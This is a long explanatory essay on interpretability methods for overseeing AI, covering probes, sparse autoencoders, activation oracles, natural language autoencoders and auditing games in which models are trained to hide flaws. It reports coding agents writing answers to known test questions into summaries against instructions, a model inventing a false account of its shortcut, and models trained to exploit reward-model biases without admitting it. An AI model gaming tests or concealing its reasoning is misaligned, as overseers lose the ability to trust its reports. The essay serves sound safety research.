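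It is still unclear how common the effect is. Researchers have reproduced it in several models, including Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a popular way of adapting a model by training a small set of added weights. That study focuses on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service adapts models such as GPT-4.1. The traits in the original study were also simple, and more complex ones may behave differently.

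### Useful tools or full understanding

After comparing probes and autoencoders, Smith and colleagues decided to give sparse autoencoder research lower priority. They had come to doubt that autoencoders find a model's true concepts, or that such concepts necessarily exist. They also argued that imperfect understanding can be useful if it helps, for example, to detect whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims. They recommended measuring a method's progress by testing it on a task that matters in its own right and comparing it with the best simple alternative. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* also argues against relying on indirect measures, such as how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations.

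Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team and worked on most of these comparisons, set out the position more fully in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. He and his team recommend starting from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, choosing a task that measures progress on it, and trying simple methods first. On this view, researchers should use a readable feature where it helps and a probe where that works better.

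Leo Gao of OpenAI replied the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which defends the goal of understanding networks completely, from their smallest parts upward. One of his two main reasons is that tests from outside may not reveal whether a model is scheming, because very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. The other is that researchers need to know why a safety method works to judge whether it will keep working on future systems, which may differ greatly from current ones. He compares mechanistic understanding to a debugger, which lets a programmer watch a program run and notice wrong assumptions that printing a few values would never have exposed.

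The disagreement is partly about feedback. A pragmatic researcher can see within weeks whether a detector works, but only on tasks with known answers, and nobody has a reliable set of real examples of scheming. An ambitious researcher hopes to understand the mechanism without such examples, but can spend years on explanations without knowing whether they are getting closer to being useful. The probes' success on harmful requests supports the pragmatic view for problems that people can label, but does little to weaken Gao's first reason.

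Gao wants people to understand the network, but his reasons would also apply to an AI overseer that used its own concepts, as would Kästner and Crook's argument from safety. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs the research lab Transluce, has defended a third position, in which AI systems learn to do the interpreting.

Gao and colleagues have also tried to make the models themselves easier to read. In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained small language models in which nearly all the weights had to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed every part that a given task didn't need and examined what was left.

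One task was to close a quotation in Python code with the same kind of mark that opened it. The remaining circuit was small enough to describe in full. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model outputs the matching mark. For tasks like this, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

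The sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. For a model of a given size, making the weights sparser made the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models offered a better trade-off between simplicity and capability, but the researchers had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than current commercial models have.

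This inefficiency might mean that the most efficient way to compute something is often hard for people to read. But part of it comes from hardware and training methods that suit ordinary networks, and better methods could reduce it. A network with few connections is also easier for an algorithm to analyse, so an AI overseer might benefit from the same restriction even if the circuits don't correspond to anything people recognise. Developers are unlikely to accept this inefficiency in their main models. Gao and colleagues suggest using sparse models to explain ordinary ones instead, and report early results. An overseer would then have to show that the readable model works the same way as the one people use.

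## Experiments in which an AI system does the interpreting

Steinhardt proposes having an AI system do the interpreting. Researchers can then give the system the same information in different forms and measure which form it uses best. If it does best with forms that suit people, that would lend some support to the claim that overseeing more capable AI requires concepts humans can understand, while better results with forms that nobody can read would weaken it somewhat.

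### Statistical models written for a machine reader

Analysts often choose statistical models that people can read, such as short equations or small decision trees. Existing software presents these models in forms meant for people, often charts, that AI agents can find hard to use. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents design models for AI systems to read instead.

Each design is a short program that learns to predict a number from a table of data and then prints a summary of what it has learned. To measure how readable a summary was, the researchers gave it to a language model, usually GPT-4o, and asked questions that it had to answer from the summary alone. In one example, they generated data from the rule y = 3x₀ + 2x₁, added some noise, and included a third quantity, x₂, that had no effect. A standard method learned the equation

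y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01.

One question was what this model predicts when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0. The answer is 5.97. Another was which input would produce a given target output. Of four questions about the equation, GPT-4o failed only the one about the target output, although a person could answer it with a subtraction and a division.

The researchers wrote 200 tests of this kind and held back 157. A coding agent, either Claude Code or Codex, repeatedly changed the program and measured its accuracy on 65 datasets and its readability on the other 43 tests. Nine runs produced 467 working designs, which the researchers compared with 16 existing models.

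| Model | Prediction error, ranked from 0 (best) to 1 (worst) | Held-back tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, an existing model that is accurate but hard to read | 0.16 | 17% |
| Ordinary linear regression | between 0.60 and 0.82 | 69% |
| HingeEBM, designed by an agent | 0.19 | 71% |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline, designed by an agent | 0.36 | 80% |

The best designs were nearly as accurate as TabPFN and at least as readable as linear regression. The designs from one run also did well on 16 new datasets. When GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the questions instead of GPT-4o, the scores were similar (correlations of 0.83 and 0.85).

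Some designs scored well because the agents, against their instructions, had written answers to the 43 known questions into the printed summaries. These designs did much worse on the held-back tests. Training an AI system to write explanations that pass a fixed set of questions will probably cause the same problem.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether the new models helped AI agents analyse data. They used 13 datasets, each with a question that experts had already studied, and GPT-4o scored the agents' work against the experts' analysis. With the new models, the average score rose by 72.5% for GitHub Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 47.0% for Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 32.3% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and 7.9% for Codex with GPT-5.3. Recommending packages designed for people made little difference. Codex, the strongest agent, gained the least. It had less room to improve, but stronger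 agents may also depend less on how a model is presented.

The study didn't test whether people can read the new models, but the researchers' analysis of ten good ones suggests that they often could. The agents kept the summaries short by limiting the depth of a decision tree or the number of inputs, rounding numbers, or reducing the model to a single equation. Researchers have long recommended the same measures for human readers. Some established models that people usually study with charts did badly because their printed text grows with the data. AI readers in this study needed text instead of pictures, but not unfamiliar concepts.

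However, a readable summary can differ from the model it describes. Eight of the ten designs simplified what they printed. HingeEBM, for example, prints a single slope for each input even where the actual effect bends. Suppose a prediction rises by 2 for every unit of an input up to 5 and then stops rising. For inputs spread evenly from 0 to 10, the best straight line rises by 1 per unit, which is wrong in both halves. A reader would learn the direction of the effect, but not that the prediction stops rising at 5. An overseer who relied on such a summary would need to know where it was only approximate.

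### Answering from a list of concepts

A table of data already has named columns, but a neural network's activations don't. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, trained an AI interpreter that has to find its own concepts. Steinhardt is one of the researchers. Their system studies Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in four steps:

1. Llama processes a prompt, and the researchers record 4,096 activations for each word fragment in one layer.
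2. An encoder compares these activations with a dictionary of 32,768 directions and keeps the 16 that are most active.
3. The encoder converts the 16 concepts into a new list of activations.
4. A decoder, which is a copy of Llama with some added weights, receives this new list and a question in English, and writes an answer.

The encoder's calculation is

a′ = W_emb · Top16(W_enc · a + b),

where a is the original list of activations, W_enc contains the dictionary, b is a list of constants, Top16 replaces everything except the 16 largest values with zero, and W_emb makes the conversion. The encoder never receives the question, so it has to choose concepts that are useful for many questions. The decoder never receives the original activations, so it can only learn about them through the list.

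Most of the training needs no labelled examples. Llama processes the first 32 tokens (words or word fragments) of a 48-token passage of web text. The encoder compresses Llama's activations for the last 16 of those 32 tokens, and from the result the decoder predicts the 16 tokens that follow. Training adjusts both to improve the prediction. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder on questions about what Llama has assumed about a user, such as whether the user is married.

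A separate program labels the concepts in English so that people can inspect them, but the decoder doesn't use the labels. In one test, a user whose background information implied he was male asked about hormonal imbalances. The active concepts included one labelled as responding to the name "Luis" and another to "Jeff". Neither name was relevant to the question, but both concepts are evidence of how Llama represented the user, so a concept can help the decoder even when its label would puzzle a person.

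With enough training, the decoder answered questions about users as accurately as LatentQA, an earlier kind of interpreter that receives all the activations. In a harder test, the researchers used jailbreaks that made Llama give instructions for harmful actions, such as building a bomb, and asked the decoder what the assistant was thinking about. When the jailbreak presented the instructions as part of a dream, the decoder recognised the harmful action 50% of the time, compared with under 30% for the other methods. But on harder tasks the list sometimes left out information the decoder needed. When the jailbreak hid the request in a storytelling game, giving the decoder the full activations instead of the list more than tripled its score.

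The decoder could also reveal things that Llama didn't report. The researchers asked Llama for large prime numbers and included each answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to invent a clever trick. The decoder revealed the real shortcut much more often, and again did best without the list.

Steinhardt (2025) argues in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* that sparse features are good because people can inspect them, not because they undo superposition. In his plan, an AI assistant learns to understand a particular model better than any person does, and researchers then extract that knowledge, either through a list of concepts or by rewarding the assistant for claims that people can test. He thus comes close to rejecting the view that oversight requires concepts humans can understand, while accepting that it requires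 claims humans can check.

One result suggests that short lists also help machines, which would be an advantage that doesn't depend on human memory. Huang and colleagues compared a decoder trained with a list to LatentQA, which has the same design without the list and was trained on the same text and questions. The decoder trained with a list did better even after they removed the list. They suggest that training with the list made the decoder more sensitive to finer distinctions.

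The best dictionary for a person may still differ from the best one for a decoder. With enough data, an ordinary sparse autoencoder got higher readability scores than the concept encoder. It also found more directly relevant entries when the researchers inserted a known concept into Llama's activations. But when they froze this autoencoder's dictionary and trained a decoder to use it, the decoder did badly on questions about users. This is some evidence that different concepts work best for people and decoders, but it isn't conclusive, because the frozen dictionary couldn't adapt to its decoder during training.

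### Answering in words without a list

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions directly from activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to do this on about a million examples. These included questions about hidden instructions in a conversation, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks that involved predicting the words before or after the point where the activations came from.

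To ask a question, the researchers write a prompt with a placeholder for each list of activations. At each placeholder, they change the oracle's own activations h to

h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|,

where v is a list of activations from the model under study and the bars mean length. The formula makes the added part as long as h, so activations from different layers have a similar effect. The oracle then writes an answer as it would for any other prompt.

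The researchers tested their oracles on models that other teams had trained to keep secrets. One group of models gave hints about a secret word but would never state it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Other models followed hidden instructions in their prompts, and the oracle identified these correctly 59% of the time, compared with 52%. On three of four auditing tasks, the oracles matched or beat the best previous method of any kind. The oracles had never trained on activations from the altered models.

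However, an oracle doesn't show how it reached its answer. A concept list at least lets people check which concepts were available to the decoder. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) found that the oracles' answers were often too vague to test, and confidently wrong when the researchers pressed for details.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to fix these problems. The largest improvement came from new training questions. A language model split another model's written reasoning into an earlier and a later part, then wrote questions about the later part that would be hard to answer from the earlier text but might be answerable from the activations. Together with other changes, these questions raised the oracle's overall score, adjusted for guessing, from 0.244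 to 0.435, and its score for avoiding made-up details from 68.8% to 84.6%. But further training on specific tasks never made the oracle better than a simple linear probe.

The natural language autoencoder is another successor, and it doesn't need a question. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that earlier tools still leave people with complicated output to interpret. The new method instead trains two copies of the model together. One copy, the verbaliser, turns a list of activations h into a short text, and the other, the reconstructor, has to recover the activations from that text. Training reduces the average of

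|h − ĥ|²,

where ĥ is the reconstruction. In Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, the finished systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

This set-up comes close to a direct test of which text works best for an AI reader, because the goal rewards only text that the reconstructor can use, whether or not people can understand it. The researchers first trained the verbaliser on readable summaries and later penalised it for moving too far from its starting point. In early experiments without those summaries, some runs began to produce garbled text even though reconstruction kept improving. This doesn't show that garbled text would have worked better than readable text with the same amount of training.

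In the finished systems, most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points or translated them into French, and the reconstruction got only slightly worse. If the verbaliser had relied on a secret code in the wording, these changes should have made the reconstruction much worse. But the quality of the writing declined steadily during training, so training didn't preserve readability by itself.

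### Explaining oneself and explaining another model

A natural language autoencoder starts from copies of the model it explains, which may help because models seem to have an advantage in explaining themselves. In November 2025, Li, Guo and colleagues reported training language models to explain their own computations. The models learned to describe features from sparse autoencoders and to predict the effects of replacing some of a model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues summarise the result as showing that a model explained its own computations better than a different model could. Models could still learn to explain other models.

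The finding matters for more capable overseers because greater ability may not make up for representing concepts differently. A separately trained overseer might understand a concept well but, unlike a copy of the model it oversees, not recognise the direction that represents the concept in that model. The overseer and the model could still share all their human concepts, so the copy's advantage doesn't show that self-explanation depends on concepts people lack.

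A copy may share the faults of the model it is supposed to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think a verbaliser may report honestly even if the original model wouldn't, because training rewards it for describing the activations fully. This is plausible, but training rewards only the details that help reconstruct the activations. A small part of the activations can strongly affect behaviour while barely changing the reconstruction score, as with the small word part in the experiments on Claude.

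### How a fluent answer can be false

An AI interpreter can correctly answer a question about a model's internal state without interpreting that state. Activations contain a lot of information about the nearby text, so an interpreter that reads them can reconstruct the text and answer from it. Researchers call this text inversion. The interpreter is also a capable language model, so it can sometimes guess the answer from its own knowledge.

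To rule out text inversion, researchers can ask an oracle about facts that aren't in the text. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on biographies of invented people, then gave them prompts containing only a person's name. The oracles for open models recovered facts such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% before oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 did so 35% of the time. These scores are low, but the oracles must have used information that wasn't in the prompt.

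False answers can sound as convincing as true ones. In one test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, an oracle received activations from a conversation about bypassing electronic locks. It explained the model's behaviour with an unrelated story about a memorable brand name. Their autoencoder, which isn't asked a question, made similar mistakes. Given text about Korean historical records, it falsely claimed that the text mentioned a particular source. Its claims about the general subject were more reliable than its names and quotations.

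Researchers can ask an oracle the same question several times and keep only answers that mostly agree. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues found that 46.6% of an oracle's answers were right. They then asked ten times and kept an answer only when at least eight agreed. This left answers in 19.4% of cases, of which 94.3% were right. In a thousand cases, the filter would reduce wrong answers from 534 to about 11, but also right answers from 466 to about 183. It can't remove an error that the oracle makes every time.

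Researchers can also check a claim in an autoencoder's explanation by deleting it and measuring how much worse the reconstruction becomes. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too irregular to show whether an individual claim was true. True claims were also more likely than false ones to appear in the explanations for several neighbouring words. Neither check requires a person to understand the claim, but to test the checks, researchers first needed people or other AI systems to establish which claims were true.

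Changing the model's activations gives stronger evidence. In a test with the rhyme about the rabbit, the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the explanation and changed related words. They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations and added the difference to Claude Opus 4.6's activations. The model then stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and often rhymed with "mouse" or "house", although the change worked cleanly only about half the time.

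Outside evidence can also support an explanation. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations suggested that it took the user for a Russian speaker before anything in the text indicated this. The researchers later found training examples that paired English questions with untranslated foreign answers, which probably caused the fault.

Claims about what a model believes are much harder to check than claims about its text. The autoencoder often indicated that Opus 4.6 suspected a test when the model hadn't mentioned one. It did so more often when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards awareness of being tested, and tended to do so less often when they made the tests more realistic. This is good evidence that the explanations reflect something real, but it doesn't show how often they are right, because nobody can observe the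 belief directly.

Concept lists can help here, but their labels can mislead. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually mentioned the user's safety, while the decoder of Huang and colleagues mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, an active concept had a label that included legal matters. But the label also included full stops, so punctuation might have activated the concept. The decoder's explanation is better supported for Llama's mistaken belief that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder often mentioned dates, date-related concepts were active over 90% of the time, and earlier researchers had corrected the error by suppressing date-related neurons.

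### Searching for a planted flaw

In an auditing game, researchers give a model a hidden flaw, and people or AI agents try to find it. Because the researchers know what the flaw is, they can compare tools by how often each one leads to it.

In Anthropic's 2025 game, an auditor had to find the common cause of a set of behaviours in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, such as adding chocolate to recipes. The model had been trained on documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. According to the invented study, for example, reward models gave higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases without admitting it.

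Bricken and colleagues later gave the task to AI agents. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the autoencoder's training data left out the invented study. The autoencoder may have helped mainly by letting the agents search the incriminating documents, and an overseer of a real model may not have those documents.

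Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a natural language autoencoder, the agents could find the cause without access to the model's training data, and the explanations sometimes mentioned the Oxford study. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any version of the experiment. They revealed individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not what connected them. The agents could apparently make better use of a sentence stating the connection than of a list of separate features.

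The autoencoder started as a copy of the altered model, so its own weights contained knowledge of the invented study, an advantage it might not have in other cases. The output of autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not the idea of reward-model bias. An overseer who had looked only at that layer might have wrongly concluded that the model had no knowledge of why it behaved as it did.

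Giving the agents more information sometimes made them perform worse. Agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training found the Oxford documents quickly, but those that could also search the later training data did worse because they expected the flaw to come from later training and mostly searched there.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger set of games that gives exact success rates. It contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. The researchers used two methods to train in each behaviour and two to teach the model not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It had ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if at least one was right.

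| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that gets the target to write what a user would say | 53.2% |
| A helper model that supplies the first words of many answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated test | 30.9% |
| Changes to activations that should make the target more honest | 22.3% |

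The best tools gave the agent a greater quantity and variety of text to read, without looking inside the model. Tools that examined or changed activations helped with some models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, where the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models that had learned from example conversations, the rate was about 34% with or without these tools. Activation oracles were among the most useful of these tools, while sparse autoencoders gave little benefit with any type of model.

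A tool could also reveal the right evidence without helping the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Some agents used a tool too little, others couldn't separate useful output from noise, and others had good evidence but didn't turn it into the right guess. Low success rates therefore show that exposing more of a model's internals isn't enough, at least for an agent as small as Haiku 4.5. The features may still contain useful information, and a stronger agent might close the gap.

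### Interpreters that learned from human text

All these AI interpreters began as language models trained largely on text that people wrote. Their training data contains many short equations and ordinary concepts, but few if any explanations written for machines. They may succeed with familiar forms partly because of this training, and that success might not carry over to stronger systems. Testing several models doesn't remove the problem if they all learned from similar text. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 may agree about which summaries are readable because they, like people, are familiar with the same kinds of writing.

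The researchers also built human concepts into the experiments. They trained the decoders and oracles on questions in English, and language models graded many of the answers. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the first explanations for the natural language autoencoders, following instructions that suggested features such as grammar, style and the type of document. A system trained and judged in this way would tend to use human concepts even if others were more useful.

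AI interpreters that learned from human text can still learn to read activations that people can't. A person can't look at 4,096 activations and tell that a user is male or that a model is representing a secret word. An oracle sometimes can, without first turning the numbers into named features. It still answers in human terms because it was trained to. Training one such oracle, based on a model with 8 billion parameters, took only about ten hours on a single advanced chip.

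The habit may not survive further training, either. The runs that produced garbled text also started from language models, but their output stopped being readable English when nothing in training rewarded readability. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that enough training would probably have the same effect on their finished method. A stronger system that develops its own ways of storing or sharing information might also stop using readable English, unless developers deliberately reward it for continuing to do so.

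An interpreter may also be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour, even when other methods can detect it in the activations.

AI readers' training on human text is a confound. It weakens the evidence that they need human concepts more than it weakens the evidence that they need abstractions, because limits on memory and computation don't depend on what text a reader learned from. Researchers could separate the two needs by training the same interpreter with readable and unreadable summaries of equal length and comparing its accuracy on new models. Removing the concept list from the decoder didn't separate them, because it also removed the limit on length.

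## What people can learn from machine concepts and what they must still check

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that plays chess better than any person, learned by playing against itself, without human games or advice. Its concepts therefore can't come from human writing, as a language model's may, but people may still be able to learn some of them. If they can, fewer of its concepts may be impossible for people to learn than one would expect from its training.

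### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for ideas missing from human chess and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), gives the detailed results.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with others it had considered and found worse. They assumed that some concept explained the preference, and that a direction v in the network's activations represented this concept. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations for the better and the worse continuation after t moves, the direction has to satisfy

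v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t.

When a plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. Among the directions that met these conditions, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which leaves most entries at zero. They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger, disagreed about the best move. This steered the search towards ideas AlphaZero learned late in training.

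They then tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained the earlier version on some of those positions and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. To test for novelty, they checked whether each remaining concept's direction was easier to reconstruct from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This eliminated another 27.1% of the remaining candidates. At these rates, about 17 of 1,000 candidates would pass both tests.

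Many of the rejected candidates were familiar ideas or applied to a single position, so their number is not a count of alien concepts. The surviving candidates are an unrepresentative sample of what AlphaZero has learned, because the researchers kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples.

The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have won world titles. Each player attempted four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

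| Player | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. If the lessons had no effect and each changed score was equally likely to rise or fall, there would be about a 1 in 18 chance of at least 8 rises among the 10 changes. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the standard error calculated from their counts is at least 0.32. The gain is probably not just luck, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published standard error suggests.

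The study also had no comparison group that solved both sets of puzzles without the lessons, so the players may have improved through practice or because the later puzzles were easier. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may also have learned to look for strange moves in general, and they describe the result as a proof of concept.

One player at first solved none of four puzzles on one concept, then later solved two of four. In one of the earlier puzzles, the player had moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further up the board to provoke a pawn advance, then withdrew it to the same square. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, which let White later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Without that advance, the sacrifice loses. Strong players know about provoking weaknesses, but this combination was unfamiliar. The researchers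 could describe the concept only roughly, and they concede that it isn't obvious what its examples have in common.

The player seems to have begun using an idea that nobody could state. The puzzles tested whether players could predict AlphaZero's choices, which is one part of what makes a concept understandable to humans. But even after the lessons, the players were wrong more often than right. Some mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then rejected it.

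A sample of four is enough to show that some people can learn some of a machine's ideas, but not how many of those ideas are learnable or whether overseers with ordinary abilities could learn them. In chess, a strong program can also reliably check whether a lesson was worth learning by confirming that a move is good, but nobody has a comparable way to check whether a language model is being honest.

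The study is evidence against deep pessimism about whether people can learn machine concepts, but it doesn't show that an overseer needs concepts people can learn. The earlier version of AlphaZero learned the same concepts from examples, without names or explanations, and an AI overseer might do the same.

### New words for machine concepts

World-class players can pick up an idea from a few positions, but most people would want a word for it before discussing it. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining new words, or neologisms, for machine concepts.

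The case for coining new words for machine concepts rests on the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to agree. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". This name encourages people to assume that the model's concept is the same as theirs, while a new word would remind them that it may not be. New words can also combine with existing ones, as "house" does in "houseboat". And people tend to keep only words with a useful level of detail. They adopted "doomscroll", but would not adopt a word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table.

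Hewitt and colleagues concede that ordinary language may already be able to describe any concept if the description is long enough, but they consider this impractical, like having to describe a house every time one wants to mention it. They also argue, against those who expect models to converge on human concepts as they grow, that superhuman systems will probably widen the gap. This agrees with the later part of the curve that Olah conjectured.

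They also acknowledge that naming a concept is not the same as understanding it. They therefore want words for concepts just beyond what people already know, where a learner can make progress with help. People could have a name for a concept far beyond that and still not understand it.

The researchers create a word by adding an entry to a model's vocabulary and training only the list of numbers that represents it. In one small test, they asked a Gemma model to guess a number from 1 to 9. It strongly preferred 5 and 7, so 100 guesses had about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target, whereas ten random guesses would have a 69% chance. When the prompt included a new word for "diverse", the model's guesses varied much more.

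They also created a word for Gemma's own idea of a good answer, based on responses that Gemma had rated high or low. When they asked for extremely "good" answers in this sense, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. Asking for the opposite could make the model refuse a harmless question about tiramisu, and refusals were often among the answers Gemma rated lowest. The word thus helped people notice this pattern in the model's preferences, although the difference in average scores was small.

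Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method on seven behaviours with Gemma 3 4B. They trained each word on 2,100 examples, then asked the model what the word meant. To check the answer, they put it into the prompt in place of the word and measured whether it had the same effect. They call this plug-in evaluation. In the table, 0% is the model's usual behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the training examples.

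| Behaviour | New word | Description based on the model's answers | Best single-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Many of the model's descriptions of these words passed the test, which is surprising because nobody had trained it to describe them. But a description can pass without being accurate. The description of the word for wrong answers included advice to reply with a random word or a string of random characters, among other things. Following this advice would produce wrong answers whether or not it was what the new word meant to the model.

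Some of the synonyms made little sense to people. The researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of a word they had trained to produce single-sentence answers, and its list included "lack". When they then asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to various questions, the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. They are a reason for caution when reading messages between AI systems, because a familiar English word may affect a model in a way that no human reader would expect.

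People can also use a word to control a property that they would probably struggle to recognise by reading. Another of the new words stood for answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigned a higher probability than it did to a reference answer, which people can check by calculation. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the prompt contained the new word, compared with 28% when it contained five examples instead.

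These experiments measured how models responded to the new words, but didn't test whether the words helped people understand a model better. Singh and colleagues similarly acknowledge that it is unclear how well the scores from their readability tests reflect readability for people.

### A model that teaches its user

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the model itself do the teaching. In agentic interpretability, a person and a language model have a long conversation in which the model infers what the person knows and adapts its explanations to fit. The aim is for the person to understand the model better, and perhaps to learn concepts that no human has had before.

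Such a teacher might notice that a chess player always puts the king's safety first, and choose positions where this habit leads to the wrong move. Schut and colleagues suggested a simpler interaction for future studies, in which players try their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies. They would then learn why AlphaZero had not chosen those moves, which a fixed list of the moves it did choose may not reveal.

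These conversations are hard to evaluate. The person's replies affect what the model explains next, so two people may receive different explanations, and there is no single one to score. A good result might come from the method, the model doing the teaching or an unusually quick student.

The approach also depends on the model's cooperation. Kim and colleagues say that it may sacrifice completeness for interactivity, which makes it less suitable for high-stakes situations with potentially deceptive models, and that it isn't primarily meant to be robust against adversarial systems. A deceptive model could use information about a person to choose the false explanation that person is least likely to question.

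Their partial remedy is "open-model surgery". Researchers would talk to the model while disabling or strengthening parts of it, and ask it to explain what changed. They could then check its answers against what they had done, instead of relying on the answers alone. If disabling a component changed the model's behaviour but the model reported no change, they would have a reason to distrust it.

### Who checks the interpreter?

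If an AI interpreter reports that a model is safe, people who can't follow its work need some other reason to trust the report. They might ask another AI system to check it, but then they need a reason to trust that system too. In a chain of five systems where each checks only the one before it, and each is right 95% of the time independently of the others, the chance that all five are right is about 77%. Copies of the same model may also share a blind spot, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

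Several interpreters that examine the model directly can catch one another's mistakes. But someone still has to know that the interpreters are independent enough for their agreement to count as evidence.

Something like this regress already occurs in AI development. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who says staff have little choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read another copy's output.

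People have good grounds for trust only if the chain ends with something they can assess for themselves. They might understand the interpreter's mechanism, test one of its claims, or rely on its record in cases with known answers.

A person could study an AI interpreter until they understood how it reached its verdicts. To do this, people would have to be able to understand everything that can affect a verdict. That understanding would be the best protection against untested inputs, because the person could work out how the interpreter would handle them. But current AI interpreters are language models, so understanding one completely is about as hard as understanding the model it checks.

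People can also be wrong about what they understand, as the contradictory explanations of a single model showed, and they can overlook a part of the model that is rarely active. To rule out these errors, they have to use their explanation to make predictions and test them.

A person can test a claim even if the interpreter's concepts are unreadable, but they have to understand what the claim predicts, how the test works and which result would count against it. In the "lack" experiment, for example, anyone can count sentences without knowing why the word shortens an answer. Replacing a feature and observing the model's output works the same way.

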